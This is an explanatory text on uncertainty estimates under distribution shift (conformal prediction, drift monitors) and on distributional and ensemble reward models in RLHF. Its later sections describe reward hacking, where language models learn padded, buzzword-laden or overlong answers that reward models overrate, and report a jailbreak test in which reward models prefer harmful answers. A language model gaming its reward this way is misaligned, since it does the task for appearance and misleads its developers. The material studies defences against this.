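The type of shift affected interval coverage more than the choice of method did. The 11 methods averaged 46% coverage on the extrapolation datasets and 81% on the two where the relation between inputs and outputs changed. Coverage tended to fall most where point errors grew most (rank correlation 0.74). A rise in errors on the first labelled cases after deployment is therefore an easily checked sign that the intervals have failed too.

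The soft-shift averages look acceptable, but most methods lost a further 5 to 10 percentage points in their worst subgroup. In the concrete, yacht and naval datasets, the subgroups are bands of the shift variable, so the worst subgroup is usually the one furthest from the training data.

Three of the datasets come from simulators and one from towing-tank tests, and each has a single shift variable. The neural methods that predict distributions all used Gaussian outputs, so the benchmark did not test mixture networks directly.

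### Weighted conformal prediction

Ordinary conformal prediction loses its guarantee under shift because the held-out scores no longer resemble the new ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restored it for covariate shift by giving each held-out case a weight:

w(x) = density of x among new inputs / density of x among held-out inputs

Take the nine held-out scores from the earlier conformal example, with a target of 80%:

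0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.9, 2.6

Suppose the cases that scored 0.9, 1.9 and 2.6 come from wet roads and the other six from dry ones, but two-thirds of the roads in use are wet. Each wet case then has a weight of (2/3)/(1/3) = 2 and each dry case a weight of (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5, for a total of 9. A new wet input adds a weight of 2, bringing the total to 11, and the method gives it an infinite score because its outcome is unknown. The threshold is the lowest score at which the running total of weights reaches 80% of 11, or 8.8. The running total is 7 at a score of 1.9 and 9 at a score of 2.6, so the threshold rises from 1.9 to 2.6. For a prediction with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, the interval widens from 6.2–13.8 to 4.8–15.2.

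If a new input has a weight of 5, the total is 14 and the threshold needs a weight of 11.2. The held-out cases supply only 9, so the interval is infinite, which amounts to abstaining. In general the method abstains when

w(x) > α/(1 − α) × (sum of the held-out weights)

For a 95% interval, this happens when the new input weighs more than one-nineteenth of all the held-out cases together.

Unequal weights also make the held-out data less informative. A common estimate of the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², which here is 81/13.5 = 6 instead of 9.

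Designers rarely know the density ratio, but they can estimate it without labels by training a classifier to distinguish new inputs from held-out ones. If the classifier gives an input probability p of being new, the input's weight is p/(1 − p), up to a constant that cancels. Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, with artificially shifted inputs and a 90% target. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 82.2% of outcomes, while weighted intervals covered 90.8% with the true ratio and 91.0% with an estimated one.

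The guarantee needs an unchanged relation between x and y, and every input met in use must have been possible in the held-out data. The hard shifts in the benchmark all violate one of these conditions. These are the results for the weighted method:

| Dataset | Effective sample size, soft shift | Abstention, soft shift | Abstention, hard shift | Interval coverage on answered points, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
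| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 97% | 67% |
| Energy | 12 | 54% | 100% | None answered |
| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht | 7 | 76% | 100% | None answered |
| Naval | 130 | 0% | 100% | None answered |
| Turbofan | 203 | 1% | 37% | 97% |
| Air quality | 125 | 0% | 68% | 95% |

Under hard shift, the method abstained on 85% of points on average, and on 98% when it had to extrapolate. Abstaining is right where the held-out data contain nothing relevant. On the concrete data, however, the method answered only about eight cases per run and covered just 67% of them. The true density ratio for these inputs is infinite, but the classifier gave them ordinary weights. On the turbofan and air-quality data, the method did well on the points it answered, but no theorem guaranteed this result because the relation between inputs and outputs had changed.

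Abstention under soft shift comes mostly from small samples. A 95% interval needs at least 19 held-out cases even with equal weights, and the energy and yacht data had effective sample sizes of 12 and 7. On the six datasets where Lawal and colleagues knew the exact density ratio, abstention was 28% with the exact ratio and 26% with an estimated one. More held-out data would therefore help more than a better classifier for estimating the ratio.

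Even when its conditions hold, this guarantee, like the ordinary one, is only an average over possible held-out sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) studies coverage for the single set the designer has. Without shift, coverage falls below the target for about half of large held-out sets, and weighting usually makes coverage vary more from set to set.

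The remedy is to aim for more than 95%, by a margin that depends on the shift. Suppose a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the old data and about 1% of the new, so that its density ratio, new to old, is about 21. Earlier bounds treat the held-out set as if it were 21 times smaller. Pournaderi proves that the main term in the margin depends on the average ratio over the 5% of new inputs where it is largest, which is only about 5.2 here. If the ratio can reach 4 and nothing else is known about it, a 95% interval that holds for 95% of held-out sets still needs about 1,100 held-out cases to be finite.

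### How the intervals fail

Decision trees, a common alternative to networks for tabular data, give the same output for every input beyond their last split. On the energy data, the quantile forest and the conformal quantile trees predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh/m² at 40% glazing, the value they had learned at 25%, while the true average was 25.4. The intervals from tree-based methods that never abstain covered 2% to 4% of these outcomes and none of the yacht outcomes. Conformal calibration did not help, because it widens the interval by an amount learned on data where the trees were accurate.

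A Gaussian process returns to its prior mean and variance far from the data, so its intervals widen. Their coverage there depends on the kernel (the function that sets how quickly the correlation between outputs fades with distance), and the kernel that suits that region can't be determined from the training data. On the naval data, a standard kernel gave intervals that covered every outcome but were twice as wide as the target's whole range. Tuning on the training data led to a different kernel, which cut coverage to 80% with intervals still 1.39 times the range. On the energy data, the same kind of switch raised coverage from 8% to 48%.

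The ensemble's intervals were wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65, but they covered only 60% of outcomes. Its members disagreed more on harder inputs, but too little to make the intervals wide enough. An abstention rule that ranks inputs by interval width could still use these widths, but a rule based on a fixed cost could not. Rescaling the widths with labelled data from the new regime might correct them. Lawal and colleagues did not test this, or whether a scaling factor fitted on the old data would also work in the new regime.

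### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

Networks that read images or other complex inputs can also fail through feature collapse. Suppose a network trained on photographs of asphalt learns to predict braking distance from the road's brightness alone, since wet asphalt is dark and dry asphalt is light. Pale gravel then produces the same internal features as dry asphalt, so the output layer predicts a short distance with a small variance. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) attributes the problem to training itself, which can lead a network to discard information that the training task does not need.

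Putting a Gaussian process on top of a network's features does not solve feature collapse, in which the network maps unfamiliar inputs to features like those of the training data. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) explains that the Gaussian process makes confident predictions wherever the features resemble training features, and that the usual objective for training it together with the network encourages collapse.

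The layer constraint in SNGP is meant to prevent this collapse. In simulations by Wizgall and colleagues, SNGP's estimates of epistemic uncertainty correlated at 0.65 with the true values, compared with 0.38 for a Gaussian process on unconstrained features, though the two methods also differ in other ways. In separate tests that added only the constraint, Laplace methods improved more in deeper networks, because deeper networks preserved distances worst without it. SNGP still missed most of the unfamiliar combinations of ordinary values in the red-wine test.

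*How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) tested ten methods on eight image datasets and four variants, with 90% intervals calibrated on held-out images. When the test images were similar to the training images, the intervals covered close to 90% of the true values. When networks trained on images of 50 to 150 cells were tested on images of 1 to 200 cells, the intervals from an ensemble of Gaussian networks covered only about 59% of the true counts. Coverage fell steadily as the range of counts in the training images narrowed. On the six real datasets, none of the five methods that give a prediction for every image reached 90% coverage, and on heart scans they covered 60% to 80%.

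Gustafsson and colleagues also let a network abstain when an image's features were unlike the training features. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to the training features and rejected images with a density lower than that of 95% of the held-out images:

| Dataset | Acceptance rate | Interval coverage, all images | Interval coverage, accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell counts, wider range (synthetic) | 54% | 54% | 89% |
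| Heart volume (real) | 71% | 73% | 75% |

On the heart scans, the rule rejected 29% of the images and hardly improved the results on the rest. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain the gap between synthetic and real data, but suggested that real images may need better density models. Feature collapse would produce the same pattern, because a density model fitted to the features cannot detect differences that are missing from them. Using the predicted variance as the abstention score helped even less on the synthetic data.

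### A test before deployment

The following procedure combines the recommendations of Lawal and colleagues with the other results above.

1. **Build a graded shift.** Choose the variable along which use will differ from the data, such as age, temperature or place. Make a random split, a soft shift and a hard shift. Add a split by date, because a change in the relation between inputs and target may appear only over time.
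2. **Keep repeated measurements together.** When Lawal and colleagues calibrated on random rows instead of whole engines, conformal intervals lost 2 to 6 points of coverage on new engines, and up to 12 points in the worst band of remaining life.
3. **Tune on the training side only, and test several settings.** Improvements found in validation had a rank correlation of 0.33 with improvements on the random split, 0.40 under soft shift and 0.04 under hard shift. The tuned version beat the default in only 49% of hard-shift runs.
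4. **Report more than the average.** Give interval coverage, width and point error at each degree of shift, along with interval coverage in the worst subgroup. If the system can abstain, add its abstention rate, the number of answered cases and the effective sample size.
5. **Set the limits of use from the results.** Beyond the last degree of shift that passes, the system should abstain unless new labelled measurements or a physical law, such as strength that never falls with age, support the prediction.
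6. **Plan for the abstentions.** A fallback that can handle 5% of cases will be overwhelmed if the system abstains on 85%.

### Monitoring after deployment

A test on earlier data can miss a later change. On held-out hours from before December, the intervals of four methods tested on the air-quality sensor covered 93% to 97% of outcomes. From December to March, monthly coverage was 77% to 84% for the ensemble and 69% to 74% for the Gaussian process.

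*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that detects when new data differ from the held-out data. For each new case with a known outcome, the monitor computes a p-value, roughly the share of held-out scores at least as large as the new case's score. If nothing has changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against this even spread. For example, a bet on small p-values multiplies the money by 1.5 − p, which averages 1 when nothing has changed. Thirteen p-values of 0.05 in a row would multiply the money by about 125. If the alarm sounds when the money reaches 100 units, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

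The monitor weights the held-out scores as in weighted conformal prediction, so it can adapt to mild changes in the inputs. A second monitor looks at the inputs alone, and the pair suggests a diagnosis:

| Input monitor | Main monitor | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild change in the inputs, which the weights correct |
| Alarm | Alarm | Change in the inputs too large to correct |
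| No alarm | Alarm | Change in the relation between inputs and target |

If the inputs and the relation change together, the pair will point to the inputs alone.

Prinster and colleagues measured how many labelled cases the main monitor needed to detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. When the probability of ever raising a false alarm was limited to 1%, the monitor needed an average of 116 cases on medical-spending data, 190 on bicycle rentals and 173 on superconductors. A method that tracks missed intervals directly needed 537, 603 and 803. The monitor's advantage was smaller under a looser standard that limits only how often false alarms occur. It then needed 102, 156 and 143 cases, and the other method needed 111, 154 and 193.

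Outcomes can also arrive slowly. If each strength test on concrete takes a year, an alarm after 116 results comes too late for the first structures, and only an abstention rule based on the inputs can protect them. Sensor drift doesn't show in the inputs, so the sensor's owner has to keep taking occasional reference measurements.

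## Reward models that predict a distribution of scores

Like a planner, a language model trained against learned scores searches for whatever scores highest, and this moves it away from the data the scores were learned from.

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r, so that the probability of choosing answer 1 over answer 2 is

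1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88% chance of being preferred. An optimiser then adjusts the language model to raise its average score, minus a penalty with weight β for moving away from its starting behaviour.

A single score cannot show that raters disagree about an answer, or that the reward model was trained on nothing like it. The language model can then learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates, which researchers call reward hacking. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks for a brief, practical tip, and the reward model gives 20 points to a long answer full of buzzwords and 8 to a short, useful one.

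### Raters who disagree

Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that with hidden context and plenty of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry scores rank answers by their Borda count. This is the average probability that an answer beats the others, and it can rank answers differently from their average value. In one of their examples, three groups of raters value three answers as follows:

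| Answer | 60% of raters | 30% of raters | 10% of raters | Average value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 25% |

The reward model ranks B first, although A's average value is more than twice B's and most raters prefer A to B. B wins more comparisons overall because it beats C so often, and the comparisons do not record the size of a win.

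One group of raters might give an answer 0 while an equally large group gives it 10, and both groups might give another answer 5. Each answer wins half of the comparisons between them, so an ordinary reward model gives them the same score, although half the raters find the first one worthless.

Distributional preference learning makes the reward model output a distribution of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried two forms. In the first, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is

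Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

In the second version, the network outputs probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores. The probability that one response is preferred to another is the probability that a draw from its score distribution exceeds a draw from the other's, with ties counting half. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the raters' choices in both versions.

Suppose half the raters give one answer a 0 and half give it a 10, while every rater gives another answer a 5. For the divisive answer, a reward model with a Gaussian output should ideally predict a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, and one with a categorical output should put half the probability on 0 and half on 10. For the other answer, both should put all the probability at 5. A cautious rule can then rank answers by a low quantile. The 1% quantile of the divisive answer is −6.6 under the Gaussian, a score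 no rater would give, and 0 under the categorical output. Both are below 5, so the rule picks the answer that everyone accepts.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

If raters compare these two answers only with each other, the formula gives 50% for equal means whatever the variances. Detecting the spread requires comparisons with other answers. For example, if every rater gives a third answer 7 and a fourth 3, the divisive answer wins half its comparisons against each of them, even though the third always beats the fourth. A wide distribution fits this pattern, which no single score can do.

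The comparisons still don't show how wide the distribution is, because the raters would have made the same choices if the two groups had scored the divisive answer 2 and 8, or −100 and 100. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this to prove that no method that sees only comparisons can always identify the answer with the higher average value. In the proof, one answer is worth 0 to everyone. Another is worth either 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest, or 1 to half and −3 to the rest. Its average value is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second, but half the raters prefer it in both, so the comparisons can't distinguish the two cases.

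The scale of the rewards is also arbitrary. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that multiplying all the rewards for a prompt and their noise by the same positive factor leaves every choice probability unchanged. A ranking by quantile also stays the same, because μ − 2.33σ is multiplied by that factor for every answer, but a ranking by mean minus variance can change. With a penalty of half the variance, an answer with mean 3 and standard deviation 2 scores 1 and ranks below an answer with mean 1.5 and no uncertainty. If all the means and standard deviations are halved, the first answer still scores 1, but the second scores 0.75 and ranks below it.

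One remedy is to ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer. Khorasani and colleagues give each comparison the score (reward gap − margin) / scale, where the margin comes from the stated strength, and prove under what conditions known margins determine the scale. If the margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 3 for A over C, adding the first two scores and subtracting the third cancels the rewards and leaves 1/scale. If the third margin were 2, the result would be 0 and the scale would stay unknown.

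A single comparison cannot determine the scale, and most of their training prompts had only one pair of answers, so they fitted one scale function across all prompts. They do not claim that this function recovers the raters' noise. On 400 test prompts, their best method beat standard training in 68% of comparisons. That method also used margins and a correction for answer length, so the result does not isolate the effect of the scale.

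Another remedy is to collect ratings on a fixed scale. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) trains a model to predict quantiles of such ratings for attributes like helpfulness and harmlessness, then averages the quantiles with weights that depend on the prompt. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, the model scored 91.2, against 83.6 for a Bradley-Terry model of the same size. But ArmoRM, a same-sized model that predicts one number per attribute, scored 90.8, so most of the gain probably comes from the ratings. Averaging quantiles can erase disagreement between attributes. If everyone rates an answer 10 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, equal weights put every quantile at 5.

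### The jailbreak test

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the cautious rule on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. They used a public set of comparisons in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The objective could be inferred from the prompt, so the researchers made it hidden context by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective.

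They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model as the reward model, then tested it on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the harmful answer scored higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary comparisons in which the reward model scored the raters' preferred answer higher.

| Reward model | Training comparisons | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
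|---|---|---|---|
| One score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without the cautious rule, the distributional models did worse than the ordinary one. With it, the categorical model preferred the harmful answer in about 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the ordinary model. Harmful answers tend to be helpful, so they score high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness, which widens the predicted distribution.

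The experiment measured only which of two existing answers scored higher. Nobody trained a chatbot to maximize these scores, and such training would push the chatbot toward harmful answers whose predicted spread is too small. The researchers also built the disagreement into the data, so the gain may be smaller where raters disagree less sharply.

### Ensembles and the errors they share

The padded answer in the example from Pan and colleagues scored 20 because the reward model made a mistake, and rater disagreement doesn't necessarily reveal such mistakes. An ensemble of reward models might reveal them, if the other models make different mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues proposed three ways to combine the scores: take the mean, take the minimum, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean.

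Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula:

cautious score = −β log(average of exp(−r/β))

An imaginary adversary may shift probability toward low scores but pays for each shift, with β as the price. They reuse the weight β from the language model's training for this price, though the two could differ. If the scores are Gaussian, the formula becomes μ − σ²/(2β). Take ten reward models, of which eight give an answer 2 points and two give it −2:

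| β | Cautious score | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

A large β gives a value near the mean, 1.2, and a small β gives one near the minimum, −2. At β = 0.25 the variance rule fails, because it gives a value below the lowest score from any member. Hahami and colleagues, who ran no experiments, also show that someone who averages over the uncertainty, with no adversary, should add σ²/(2β) instead of subtracting it, so subtracting it needs a separate justification.

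*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles of five reward models. For each task and model size, the researchers trained 25 reward models, using five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. The models had nearly equal accuracy on data similar to their training data. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they gave their top scores to different answers more than half the time on two of the three tasks. Ensembles of models from different pretraining runs were more robust to optimisation than ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning run, and both were more robust than a single model.

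Reward model ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because their members shared some errors. Assistants still overused formulaic answer formats, and summarisers trained for quality still wrote summaries that were too long.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no statistic computed from the scores alone can reveal an error that every member of the ensemble shares. If every model overrates padded answers by 2 points, the scores are the same as if those answers really were 2 points better. Adding members does little to reduce correlated errors. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of a five-member ensemble's error is 60% of a single model's, and adding more members never brings it below 50%.

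They also tested five reward models on arithmetic word problems, where the right answer is known. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and at least one was correct for 44 of them. Picking the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct one for 12 problems, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the models gave 13. The best single model gave 9, and the mean score beat the average single model by 2.8 percentage points. The one extra correct answer with the penalty isn't evidence of a benefit, but the test is too small to rule out a modest one.

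Outside evidence, such as answers that can be checked or new human ratings of the highest-scoring answers, can address the shared-error objection.

### Penalising predicted spread during training

The clearest positive result for language models comes from Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*. Their reward model predicts a Gaussian for each answer. They measure uncertainty by how much this Gaussian overlaps, on average, with those of other recent answers, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical Gaussians, and subtract ten times this number from the mean. They then trained a language model with 3 billion parameters and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with GPT-4o's:

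| Score used in training | Steps before decline | Peak win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 640 | 49.1% |
| Ensemble mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Ensemble minimum | 896 | 50.3% |
| Ensemble mean minus half the variance | 896 | 47.8% |
| Overlap penalty | 960 | 54.7% |

The win rate before training was 14.6%. A penalty five times as large prevented stable learning. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation worked less well than the overlap penalty.

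It isn't clear that the gain comes from avoiding uncertain answers. The overlap also depends on the mean, because an answer with an unusually high or low score overlaps less with the others. Suppose the recent means are spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and every predicted standard deviation is also 1. An answer with mean 0 then has an overlap of 0.89 and a penalised score of −8.9. An answer with mean −2 has an overlap of 0.60 and a penalised score of −8.0, so the answer with the lower mean ranks higher. The penalty also increases the lead of high-scoring answers.

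Pan and colleagues use the width of a conformal interval around the predicted score. Their training method compares answers to the same prompt in groups, and each answer's influence depends on how far its score lies from the group's mean. They multiply this influence by

signal variance / (signal variance + the answer's noise variance)

where the noise variance comes from the interval's width and the signal variance is what remains of the group's variance after subtracting the average noise. A wide interval would shrink the influence of the padded answer. But the method keeps the plain group mean, which the padded answer has pulled up to 9, so the useful answer at 8 still counts as below average.

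The reported experiments cover only prediction, although the abstract says the method reduces reward hacking. On three datasets, the half of the answers with the narrowest intervals had smaller errors than the half that any rival method chose. Pan and colleagues leave wider tests of language-model training to future work and note that their calibration data may become unrepresentative as the language model changes.

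*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 93.6% fewer incidents when a program discounts rewards by both ensemble disagreement and rater variance. The test used small grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares, so it is weak evidence about language models.

### Disagreement and ignorance

Rater disagreement and uncertainty from limited data need to be handled differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues state that the spread their model predicts does not measure uncertainty from limited data. Penalising a wide spread steers a language model away from divisive answers, but an answer unlike any in the training comparisons may still get a narrow distribution.

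Sun and colleagues found that their overlap measure responds to both. It rose as they reversed up to half of the training labels, then fell as they reversed more and the reversed preference became the consistent one. It was also higher on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat. The measure is therefore a broader warning than rater spread alone, but a developer cannot tell from a high value whether to collect more comparisons.

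Some reward models represent rater noise separately from their own uncertainty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a random internal representation of each answer for the first and a distribution over the last layer's weights for the second. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) does not model rater noise, and penalises answers whose internal features lie far from those of the initial language model's answers. This penalty could catch an error that all members of an ensemble share, if the answers that exploit it have unusual features.

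A developer who only wants to avoid answers that some raters find very bad may not need to separate the causes of the spread in scores, because a low quantile is the right target whatever the cause. But this kind of caution can hurt minorities. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot learns from students who are mostly well off and would rather not read about a grant for poorer applicants. Suppose mentioning the grant is worth −1 to 80% of students and +20 to the other 20%, while leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. Mentioning it is worth 3.2 on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons and its 1% quantile is −1, so the ordinary reward model and the cautious rule both leave it out. If the reward model received the student's income as an input, most of the disagreement would disappear, and the chatbot could mention the grant to the students who need it.
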